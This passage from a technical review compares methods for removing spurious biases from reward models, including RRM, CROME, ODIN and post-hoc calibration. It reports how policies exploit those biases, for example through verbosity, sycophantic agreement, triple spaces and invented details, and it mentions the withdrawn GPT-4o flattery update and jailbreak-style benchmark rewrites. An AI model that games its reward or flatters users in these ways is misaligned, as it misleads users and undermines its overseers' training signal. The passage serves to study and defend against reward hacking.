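RRM's added pairs don't change this preference. Both answers are preferred to an answer about boiling eggs under the Australia prompt, and they tie under the egg prompt, where the user has expressed no opinion to agree with. A reward model has to read the prompt and the answer together to recognise agreement, so RRM's definition counts agreement as part of how well the answer serves the prompt. RRM could weaken a preference for the words "You're right", since those are visible in the answer alone, but a policy could still learn to agree in other words.

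The same limit applies to a reward that favours long answers to technical questions and short answers to casual ones. RRM would treat this pattern as a legitimate effect of the prompt. That may be an advantage for length, because the right length depends on the question.

### CROME: listing virtues instead of biases

CROME, the method that Srivastava and colleagues propose, uses a language model to list the few properties that make an answer good, which may be feasible even though designers can't list every spurious property. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads each prompt and names five "causal attributes", such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. An improved version of a rejected answer should rank above the original, and a chosen answer should rank above its degraded version. With five attributes and two original answers, each pair yields ten new comparisons.

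In one example, the prompt asks for a table of two causes of global warming. Editing the rejected answer for accuracy added explanations of how greenhouse gases trap heat, while editing it for conciseness made it shorter. The edited answer is the winner in each pair, so an edit for accuracy can also reward length, and CROME needs a way to cancel this.

It uses ties like RRM's. Two answers, often an original and its edited version, appear under an unrelated question with the label "tie". Srivastava and colleagues took two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, and put them under a question about computer cables. The accuracy of the edit no longer matters there, but the extra length is still present, so the reward model should learn not to reward it. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

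$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\Big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and reaches 1.13 when they differ by 2. As in RRM, a filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

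The 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* includes a theorem about why a list of biases might be unnecessary. If the true reward depends on $k$ causal attributes, there are $\ell$ spurious ones, and the reward model learns from $m$ edited examples, one part of the error bound grows as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

With five causal attributes, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious properties raises this term by only about 41%, so handling hundreds of unknown biases would require little extra data. But the theorem assumes perfect edits, attributes that are either present or absent, and spurious properties that don't change when the causal ones do. The global warming example breaks the last assumption, because the more accurate answer is longer. Srivastava and colleagues describe the result as an indication of how CROME might work rather than a prediction of its performance.

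### How robust CROME is

Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME on reWordBench, which rewrites RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The rewrites include typing errors, paraphrases, extra quotation marks and irrelevant web addresses. The dataset wasn't public, so they rebuilt it from its description. CROME beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewrite, with an average gain of 9.1 points, although they had deliberately kept these rewrites out of its training data.

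CROME's gain over RRM varies widely around the average. Four of the rewrites put a known jailbreak, an instruction meant to defeat a model's safety training, before a harmful request. CROME beat RRM by 28 to 51 points on three of them and by only 1.8 on the fourth. Those three gains make up about 61% of the total, and the average over the other 20 rewrites is 4.1 points. CROME did 31 points worse than RRM on a rewrite that pastes the losing program after the winning one, where it never runs. On most changes to wording and punctuation, CROME gained 3 to 8 points, which is useful but doesn't amount to invariance.

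CROME was right on 83.2% of the RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary reward model. A reward model that always preferred short answers would do even better on this subset, but CROME also averaged 87.8% on RewardBench as a whole, so it can't have been doing that. Some of the gain may come from edits for conciseness, which explicitly teach that a shorter version is better. If so, CROME reduced the length bias partly by learning to prefer shorter answers, and not only by learning to ignore length.

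After DPO with CROME, the policies still wrote long answers, averaging 3,445 characters, only 4% fewer than with the ordinary reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, while the raw rate rose from 77.7% to 78.5%. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the length adjustment, which is less reliable when a policy writes few short answers. The improvement is encouraging, but the 7.5-point gain is probably less certain than it appears.

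Srivastava and colleagues suggest that CROME's best-of-N results show robustness to rare spurious properties, which are more likely to turn up in a large sample. GPT-4 compared the answers that CROME and the ordinary reward model selected:

| N | CROME's answer won | Ordinary model's answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
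| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

CROME's answer won about twice as often as the ordinary reward model's at every N. Its lead in percentage points grew with N because there were fewer ties, as expected when two reward models choose from a larger pool. If rare biases had hurt the ordinary reward model more as N grew, the ratio of wins should have risen too.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested safety by using best-of-N on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and measuring how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request. With CROME, the rate rose from 32.2% at N = 2 to 39.4% at N = 32, compared with 42.1% at N = 32 for the ordinary reward model. Selecting more strongly for CROME's reward therefore made the answers less safe, though more slowly than with the ordinary model. Something in harmful answers still scores well, and the edits along the listed virtues didn't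 remove it.

### Trusting the list of virtues

CROME can counter some biases that RRM can't. If the language model lists accuracy as an attribute of the Australia question, it can change "Sydney" to "Canberra" and label the corrected answer as the better one. Training on that comparison pushes the reward model away from favouring agreement. This depends on the language model detecting the mistake, which is easy for capital cities but much harder for a disputed diagnosis or a subtle error in a proof.

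The list can also be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the procedure with five attributes that are often spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench was considerably lower than CROME's, so the editing procedure doesn't correct a bad list. If the language model lists a confident tone as something that makes an answer better, CROME will produce comparisons in which the more confident answer is preferred.

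Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a reward learned from AI labels inherits the blind spots of the model that supplied them. Srivastava and colleagues have evidence that CROME does more than copy its teacher, the model that supplies the attributes and edits. Their reward models were 2.9 points more accurate on RewardBench than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.2 points more accurate than Gemma-3-27B when Gemma was the teacher. However, a student can be more accurate than its teacher on average and still share its systematic errors. CROME's accuracy on the same benchmark also depended on the teacher, at 87.8% with Gemini and 85.2% with Gemma.

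Lu, Yang and colleagues assume that a good answer reveals what the user wanted, and they use this single criterion in place of a list of desirable qualities. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, they train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the answer and use the reconstruction error to regularise the reward model. This should count against generic padding, but an answer that repeats the user's mistaken belief could reveal the intent just as well as one that corrects it.

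### Ensembles and worst-case training

An older approach trains several reward models and combines their scores. Suppose model $k$ gives an answer the score $r_k = q + b + e_k$, where $q$ is the answer's quality, $b$ is a bias that all the models share and $e_k$ is an error peculiar to one of them. The average over $K$ models is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k = q + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

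If one of five reward models gives a bonus of 0.6 for triple spaces and the five otherwise agree, averaging their scores cuts the bonus to 0.12, and taking the lowest score removes it. But if all five learned a bonus of 0.6 for longer answers from the same raters, both the average and the lowest score keep all of it, and training more models on the same comparisons doesn't help.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) likewise says that the ensembles in early studies slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Its method adds adversarial examples to the reward model's training data, which improves robustness but can correct only the kinds of failure that the search for those examples finds.

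Max-min training replaces the trained ensemble with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that could plausibly be the true one, and optimises the policy for the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

If the true reward is in the set, the policy's true reward is at least as high as its worst-case reward over the set. Suppose every reward in the set gives quality the same weight, but 100 extra words are worth anything from −0.2 to +0.5. A change that adds 100 words and improves quality by 0.1 has a worst-case value of −0.1, so training does not favour it. If quality improves by 0.3, the worst case is +0.1 and training favours the change. This approach suits a partly informative property such as length, because the policy can still write more when the content justifies it.

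The worst-case guarantee fails if every reward in the set shares the same bias. If they all add 0.4 for a confident tone, a policy that becomes more confident and loses 0.1 in quality still gains 0.3 in the worst case. Designers can widen the set, but they must then decide which properties the rewards may disagree about, which is close to naming the biases. If the set is very wide, almost any change scores badly under some reward in it, so the policy learns little.

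### Which unlisted biases each assumption covers

The table applies these assumptions to four biases that a designer might not anticipate. Its entries follow from how the methods work, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Bias | RRM | CROME | Ensemble or max-min training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase common in chosen answers | Covered | Covered by the ties | Survives if every reward shares it |
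| Agreement with a mistaken user | Survives | Covered if the language model spots the mistake | Survives if every reward shares it |
| Confident tone | Covered where the answer alone reveals it | May get worse if the language model lists it as a virtue | Survives if every reward shares it |
| Odd formatting absent from the training data | Not directly covered | Not directly covered | Covered if the rewards disagree about it |

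"Covered" means only that the method gives the reward model a training signal against the bias. The last row may matter most for an optimised policy, which can produce text unlike anything in the preference data. Shuffling answers between prompts balances only the properties that those answers have. If none of them contains triple spaces, neither do the added comparisons, and the reward model's response to triple spaces depends on how it generalises. CROME's gains on reWordBench suggest that training on varied comparisons can help with unfamiliar formatting. However, the 2025 version of the CROME paper says that the method's ability to generalise to spurious properties very different from anything in the augmented data "remains an empirical question".

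## Direct comparisons of the methods

Most of the experiments described so far compare one new method with an ordinary reward model. Five studies also tested rival methods on the same data, and all five included ODIN. Their set-ups differ:

| Study | Methods compared with an ordinary reward model | Base model and data | Optimisation and stopping rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | Length balancing, ODIN, ALBM | Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | PPO, same training step for every policy | GPT-4o, against the ordinary policy |
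| Kim and colleagues | ODIN, counterfactual pairs | OpenLLaMA-3B, RLHFlow | PPO, no stopping rule in the main text | AlpacaEval, against Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Liu and colleagues | ODIN, RRM | Gemma-2-9b-it, RLHFlow | DPO, at most two epochs | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Length penalty, ODIN, FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | Best-of-8, or DPO for one epoch | GPT-4, against the starting model |
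| Yang and colleagues | ODIN, MMD penalty, CausalRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics; Qwen2.5-7B, dialogue | No policies for ODIN or the MMD penalty | None; accuracy on labelled pairs |

### ODIN and length balancing on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues trained one policy with each reward model and compared the policies at the same training step, after training had begun to converge. They also normalised the reward scores so that differences in scale would be less likely to make one policy move further than another. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a baseline policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The baseline answers averaged 261 tokens.

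| Policy | Average tokens | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that both older corrections did worse than no correction, and that their own method, ALBM, did better. Their sample is probably too small to support all of this. They don't give the number of prompts, but they report results for two groups of prompts, and every percentage within each group is even, as one would expect with 50 prompts per group. If so, ODIN lost by only three comparisons out of 100. ALBM won by nine, but if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about a third of the time. Only balancing's deficit of 20 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

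The comparison with the starting model favours ODIN more. The starting model's answers were only eight tokens shorter on average than the ODIN policy's, yet it lost half its comparisons with that policy and won 16%. Training with ODIN seems to have improved the answers a lot while barely lengthening them. Even the balanced policy did no worse than the starting model, although its answers were 37% shorter.

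ODIN won 26% and lost 40% on prompts where raters had originally chosen the longer answer, and won 30% and lost 22% where they had chosen the shorter one. Each group had only about 50 prompts, so neither result is conclusive, but the pattern is what one would expect if ODIN's answers were sometimes too short.

The reward models' results on fixed test data also suggest that ODIN and balancing removed too much of the preference for length. The accuracies on the two kinds of pair imply that raters chose the longer answer in roughly 59% of pairs. The ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 74%, ALBM in 60%, and both ODIN and the balanced model in 48%.

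In the original ODIN experiment, by contrast, the quality head still favoured the longer answer more often than raters did. The version that Zhao and colleagues trained from Qwen did too, favouring it in about 63% of pairs, compared with 58% for raters. ODIN therefore left too strong a preference for longer answers in two studies and too weak a preference in the third. One possible reason is that its penalty pools answers to different prompts, so the amount of bias it removes within a prompt may depend on how much answer lengths vary between prompts.

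### Conflicting results for ODIN

Kim and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both measured ODIN's effect on AlpacaEval scores. They used different opponents and base models, so the scores can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Starting model | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| Kim | Ordinary reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
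| Kim | ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| Kim | Counterfactual pairs | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |
| Liu | Ordinary reward model | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| Liu | ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| Liu | RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ODIN raised the length-controlled rate by almost 15 points but lowered the raw rate by four. This is compatible with the WebGPT results, where ODIN's shorter answers roughly tied with the ordinary policy's longer ones. On MT-Bench, ODIN scored 8.39, slightly above RRM's 8.31 and well above the ordinary reward model's 7.27.

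In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the ODIN policy did worse than the starting model on both win rates, and its raw win rate was close to the base model's 9.94% before any fine-tuning. Short answers alone can't explain these low win rates, because the policies trained on counterfactual pairs wrote answers of nearly the same length and won almost three times as often.

A failed re-implementation is a plausible explanation. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B so that every method would have the same base model, but they don't specify in the main text what data they trained it on. A faulty version is less likely in the RRM paper, because ODIN's first author, Lichang Chen, co-wrote it. Other possible explanations are that ODIN works poorly with a weak 3B reward model or that PPO needed different settings.

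ODIN and the reward model behind the 37.18% result scored almost the same on fixed test data but led to policies with length-controlled rates of 12% and 37% respectively, so the test scores don't settle the question. On the first RewardBench, ODIN was right on 49.6% of pairs and the other model on 50.6%, both about chance. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred the much shorter answer, they scored 46.3% and 49.3%.

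The large gain from counterfactual pairs is also hard to attribute to the length correction alone, because extra training data may account for some of it. The ordinary model in this comparison was an existing reward model, while the counterfactual versions were trained further on a large set of new pairs. Kim and colleagues did not include an ordinary reward model trained on the original 50,000 pairs or on an equally large set of new pairs without the correction.

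Zhao and colleagues tested ODIN in four settings. Its length-controlled win rate was above the ordinary reward model's in all of them, but usually by very little:

| Setting | Ordinary | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best-of-8 | 68.3% | 69.2% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, best-of-8 | 62.9% | 62.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, DPO | 58.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemma, DPO | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.0% | 59.5% |

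ODIN gained 3.1 points with Qwen under best-of-8. It gained less than one point in the other settings, which could easily be noise on 805 instructions. Its raw win rate also rose in three of the four settings, so it reduced length without the loss of raw win rate that Liu and colleagues saw. Except for the result from Kim and colleagues, these experiments suggest that ODIN usually helps somewhat when the measure adjusts for length.

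### ODIN against a causal penalty

Yang and colleagues compared ODIN with a causal regulariser, the MMD penalty. They trained both on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, with length as the bias to remove. Accuracy on problems from the same sources as the training data was 67.9% for the ordinary reward model, 68.8% for ODIN and 69.3% for the MMD penalty. On five other mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 83.0%, 83.2% and 83.6%, respectively.

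The MMD penalty also did slightly better than ODIN in the dialogue experiment with a planted stock phrase, leading by 0.4 points both on the main test data and on average across four outside benchmarks. But ODIN was ahead on some individual tests, including by 4.3 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety. The averages consistently favour the MMD penalty, but the differences are too small to establish that it is better. Yang and colleagues did not report policies trained with either method, so these results cover only reward models.

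No 2026 study appears to have compared a causal penalty with both ODIN and balanced data. Yang and colleagues did not test balanced data, and Bu and colleagues did not test a causal penalty. Their results can't be combined to make the comparison, because one study used mathematics problems with known answers and the other used human preferences between long answers.

### Equal length or equal training

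Researchers disagree about ODIN partly because they compared policies in different ways. In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues compared the best scores at each answer length, whereas Bu and colleagues compared one policy from each method at the same training step, regardless of how long its answers were.

Suppose a policy trained with the ordinary reward model scores 50 with answers of 206 tokens, and further training raises its score to 60 at 261 tokens. ODIN's policy scores 57 at 206 tokens. It is seven points better than the ordinary policy at equal length, but three points worse at the same training step if the ordinary policy has already reached 261 tokens. Both results are correct, but the first measures quality at a given length and the second measures which policy the judge prefers overall.

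An equal-length comparison suits a developer who has a target length and can do enough runs to reach it. Comparing at the same training step shows what a single run will produce, but the result depends partly on how fast each reward changes the policy and on any preference the judge has for longer answers. The ODIN answers that GPT-4o judged were 21% shorter than the ordinary policy's, and Bu and colleagues did not report a length-adjusted win rate.

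Best-of-8 avoids some of these problems because every reward model chooses from the same number of samples, there is no training step to pick, and rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer wins. The selected answers can still differ in length, so Zhao and colleagues reported both raw and length-controlled rates. Their best-of-8 results are therefore among the cleanest comparisons available, though they don't show what would happen under heavier optimisation.

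### Differences in data and tuning

How much accuracy a reward model loses when length bias is removed depends on how closely length tracks quality in the test data. On WebGPT, Bu and colleagues found that ODIN lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 4.6 points with three different base models, and balancing lowered it by 3.2 to 5.7. They also tested the reward models on two other datasets. On Stack, which contains technical answers, both methods lowered accuracy by more than six points. On RM-static, a subset of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the losses were only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

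Zhao and colleagues trained on the same Helpful and Harmless subset and also found little loss of accuracy. ODIN's accuracy was 0.1 points lower with Qwen and 1.4 points higher with Gemma. On the mathematics problems, where correctness determined the label and raters could not favour an answer for its length, ODIN and the MMD penalty both raised accuracy. Whether a correction appears to reduce accuracy can therefore depend on the dataset.

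ALBM was more accurate than ODIN and balancing in all five of Bu and colleagues' tests, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only two. This is reasonable evidence for letting the prompt affect how much length counts, but weaker evidence that ALBM improves on using no correction.

Some of the lost accuracy may also have originally come from the length bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two earlier length corrections often lowered accuracy on pairs where the bias favoured the right answer and raised it where the bias favoured the wrong one. The overall change therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the test contains. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which corrects the scores of finished reward models, found larger gains for strongly biased models than for weakly biased ones. Bu and colleagues found no length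 hacking with some combinations of model and data in their preliminary experiments.

Tuning is another likely source of disagreement. In all five studies, the researchers' own method had the best average result on their main measure. The researchers had more reason to find good settings for their own method, and small changes in a penalty's strength can greatly affect the results. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, a penalty weight of 0.1 left the bias largely in place, while a weight of 10 removed it but caused a significant drop in RewardBench accuracy. Giving every method the same learning rate and training time doesn't solve this, because the best settings may differ between methods.

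Comparisons between two older methods are less vulnerable to bias, since the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either. ODIN beat a length penalty in all four of Zhao and colleagues' settings, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. In the WebGPT experiment, GPT-4o compared ODIN and balancing with the same opponent rather than with each other, and ODIN did better. The MMD penalty was slightly ahead of ODIN on average accuracy. I would put more weight on these rankings than on any method's lead in the study that introduced it, but they are still based on few experiments and small margins.

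### The three families side by side

The accuracy figures below are changes from an ordinary reward model, in percentage points, across the experiments on length bias described so far.

| | Separate length output (ODIN) | Rebuilt preference data | Causal regularisation (MMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be measured | Token count of every training answer | Token counts; counterfactual pairs also need a check that edits kept the content | Length, or another named property, of every training answer |
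| What it assumes | Low correlation across a batch means little bias between answers to the same prompt | Balancing: bias is the only reason longer answers win more often. Counterfactual pairs: a language model can change length alone | The causal diagram is right, and the part of an answer unaffected by length is independent of it |
| Cost | One extra linear output and a correlation for each batch | Balancing: discarded pairs. Counterfactual pairs: about 945,000 generated from 50,000 originals | Distances between all pairs of bins, plus runs to choose the bins and penalty strength |
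| Effect on accuracy | −6.3 to +1.4 | Balancing: −8.9 to −0.1. Counterfactual pairs: near chance before and after on the first RewardBench | +0.6 and +1.4, on mathematics only |
| Effect on the policy | Shorter answers; length-controlled win rate usually higher, but much lower in one study | Balancing: mixed, with a clear loss on WebGPT. Counterfactual pairs: large gain in one study | Better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty in one study; no direct comparison with ODIN |
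| Known failure | Can still favour the longer answer to the same prompt | Balancing can penalise useful detail; edits can change content as well as length | Can penalise real differences in quality, or miss a bias that varies with the prompt |

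## Biases in released reward models and corrections made after training

Most of the reward models compared so far were built only to test a new method. Many developers instead download a finished reward model, and the makers of some recent ones curated their training data to prevent length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five released models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but start from different language models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

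### When the length bias reverses

Fein and colleagues tested length bias on grade-school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can stay correct when it is written at greater length. For each problem, they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average) from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely (477 words on average). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions.

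| Reward model | Picks the correct solution, concise | Picks the correct solution, verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 points, to only slightly above chance, when the correct solution was verbose.

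Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the developers' efforts to curate their data against verbosity. This is plausible, but they didn't train the same reward model with and without the curation. Some of the verbose solutions may also have deserved lower scores, since an 8B model wrote them and could have added mistakes or rambling.

The reversal also doesn't extend to every kind of prompt. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, all four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may have been better. But when Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation between score and length within a prompt was still slightly positive for three of the four models, and negative only for AllenAI's, at −0.06. A reward model can therefore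 favour length in general conversation and penalise it in arithmetic, and a single length penalty or bonus can't correct both.

### Hedging, list order and agreement

All five models were biased against admitting uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before short answers to questions from four benchmarks. When the correct answer had this hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy was 22.6 points lower on average than when neither had it. A wrong answer should score higher with the hedge than without it, but Skywork's Llama-based model scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of the mathematics questions.

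The same Skywork model was also 24 points more accurate on mathematics questions when the prompt listed the correct option first rather than last, but the gap was below four points on the other three benchmarks.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer at rates from 24% (Skywork's Qwen3-8B version) to 63% (DeBERTa). AllenAI's rate was 58%. The example about the capital of Australia shows the same bias, which RRM's mismatched pairs do not remove.

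Fein and colleagues also report a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was especially typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is less clearly a bias, because the analysis didn't control for quality and text typical of that model may have been better.

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it was built on, not from the comparisons it was trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that the human values they favour vary with the language model they started from. Balancing the preference data wouldn't remove the source of these differences.

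### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. Scores have since improved a lot, as a comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows:

| Reward model | Easy pairs (correct answer more elaborate) | Hard pairs (wrong answer more elaborate) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 42.1% |
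| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |

The gap between easy and hard pairs was 47 points for the earlier Gemma model and is about 10 for the newest Llama-based one. The Qwen3-8B version still has a gap of 22 points, so the training pipeline alone doesn't account for the improvement. RM-Bench also tests only for bias towards the styles it varies. The Llama-based model in the last row favours triple spaces between words, and in Fein and colleagues' test it gave higher scores to responses that agreed with mistaken users 31% of the time.

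### Searching for biases nobody has named

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found the triple spaces with a search that doesn't need a list of suspects. A language model looks at sampled answers with their rewards and proposes attributes that might raise the score. Other language models then rewrite answers to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference for attribute $A$ is the average difference in score:

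$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A=1}) - r(x,y_{A=0})\big]$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the same pairs. An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and the judge prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising attributes, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats.

The idea of testing triple spaces came from a single typing error in one sampled answer. The first proposal was "minor spelling or typographical errors", which the reward model penalised, at −0.40. Repeated words scored lower still, at −0.76, but extra spacing between words scored +0.91 and triple spaces +0.41. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

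The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases from seven of them. On unseen prompts, ten of these significantly raised the reward but made the judge significantly less likely to prefer an answer. One was an unsourced quotation attributed to a named official in answers about events that never happened. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then added plausible false details about such events. The details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time.

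These results depend on the judge being right. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy checked by hand whether the candidates were undesirable, and few people would defend invented quotations. But the ten also include brief explanations of technical terms and a suggestion that someone distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, and reasonable people could disagree about whether either is undesirable.

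The search also showed that a bias can be specific to one kind of prompt. Formatting an answer as a list changed the reward by only 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 when users asked for how-to guides. An audit that averaged over all prompts would have missed this. The search can miss biases too, because its first proposals were most reliable when some sampled answers had the attribute and others didn't. Later variations can reach rarer attributes, as they did with triple spaces, but biases may remain in the 13 topics that yielded no confirmed candidate.

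Once developers find a bias, they can create training data to correct it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual rewrites to do this for several biases, including jargon and vagueness. To isolate vagueness, a language model rewrites an answer to mention many aspects of the topic without explaining any, then writes a version of about the same length that explains the most relevant aspect in depth. The two versions differ mainly in specificity, so fine-tuning on such pairs can target vagueness without also teaching a preference about length.

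*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices, looks for superficial cues that recur in those explanations, and builds fine-tuning data to counter the cues. This improved results on two bias benchmarks for all three reward models tested and largely preserved their general accuracy.

### From a biased score to a biased policy

An audit can show that a reward model's scores are biased, but not that a policy will exploit the bias. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that some of the text their reward model favours may be very far from anything the reference policy writes. Under the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus of 0.41 for triple spaces multiplies their odds by about 60, if nothing else in the score changes. If the reference policy used triple spaces in one answer in a billion, the optimal policy would use them in about 60 in a billion,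 and training would probably never sample one. Invented details are a much greater risk because language models already produce them. Even if the reference policy included them in 1% of answers about fictitious events, a bonus of 2.52 would make them almost certain under the optimal policy.

A policy can also exploit a bias that no test measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. By OpenAI's account, offline evaluations and small trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It suspected that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*,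 a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that reward models can absorb sycophancy and other unintended biases from large, noisy datasets. They propose distilling a reward model into a written rubric that people can inspect.

### Subtracting a length curve

Several methods correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate how reward varies with length and subtract the resulting curve:

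$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat m\big(\mathrm{len}(y)\big)$$

Here $\hat m$ is a locally fitted average, so its value at 200 words depends mostly on the rewards of answers close to 200 words long. Suppose answers of about 200 words average a reward of 1.0 and answers of about 400 words average 1.6. After the correction, a 200-word answer that scored 1.3 would score 0.3 and a 400-word answer that scored 1.7 would score 0.1, so the shorter answer would rank higher.

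The curve can bend, unlike a constant penalty per token, and the method needs only scores and lengths. But it also removes credit that longer answers deserve, as balancing does. When Fein and colleagues re-tested the method, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across pooled answers from 0.316 to 0.037, but length still affected choices between answers to the same prompt.

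*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also corrects a reward model after training, but targets five style biases at once. It measures each bias with a simple quantity, such as character count for length or line-break count for paragraphing.

### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal representation instead of its final score. To find the direction associated with verbosity, they average the final-layer representations of verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for concise correct solutions, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a probe direction $p$. They then remove the part of each answer's representation $h$ that lies along it:

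$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the projection removes the representation's entire component along $p$. In a simplified reward model with two features, the reward is their sum and $p$ points along the first. An answer with features (3, 2) scores 5 and one with features (1, 3) scores 4. After the projection, they score 2 and 3, so the second answer now ranks higher.

The same procedure can correct a bias in either direction, because it removes the reward model's dependence on $p$. Accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's Qwen3-8B version. The Llama-based Skywork model's gain of 2.1 points wasn't statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as on concise ones, because its apparent skill had come entirely from length.

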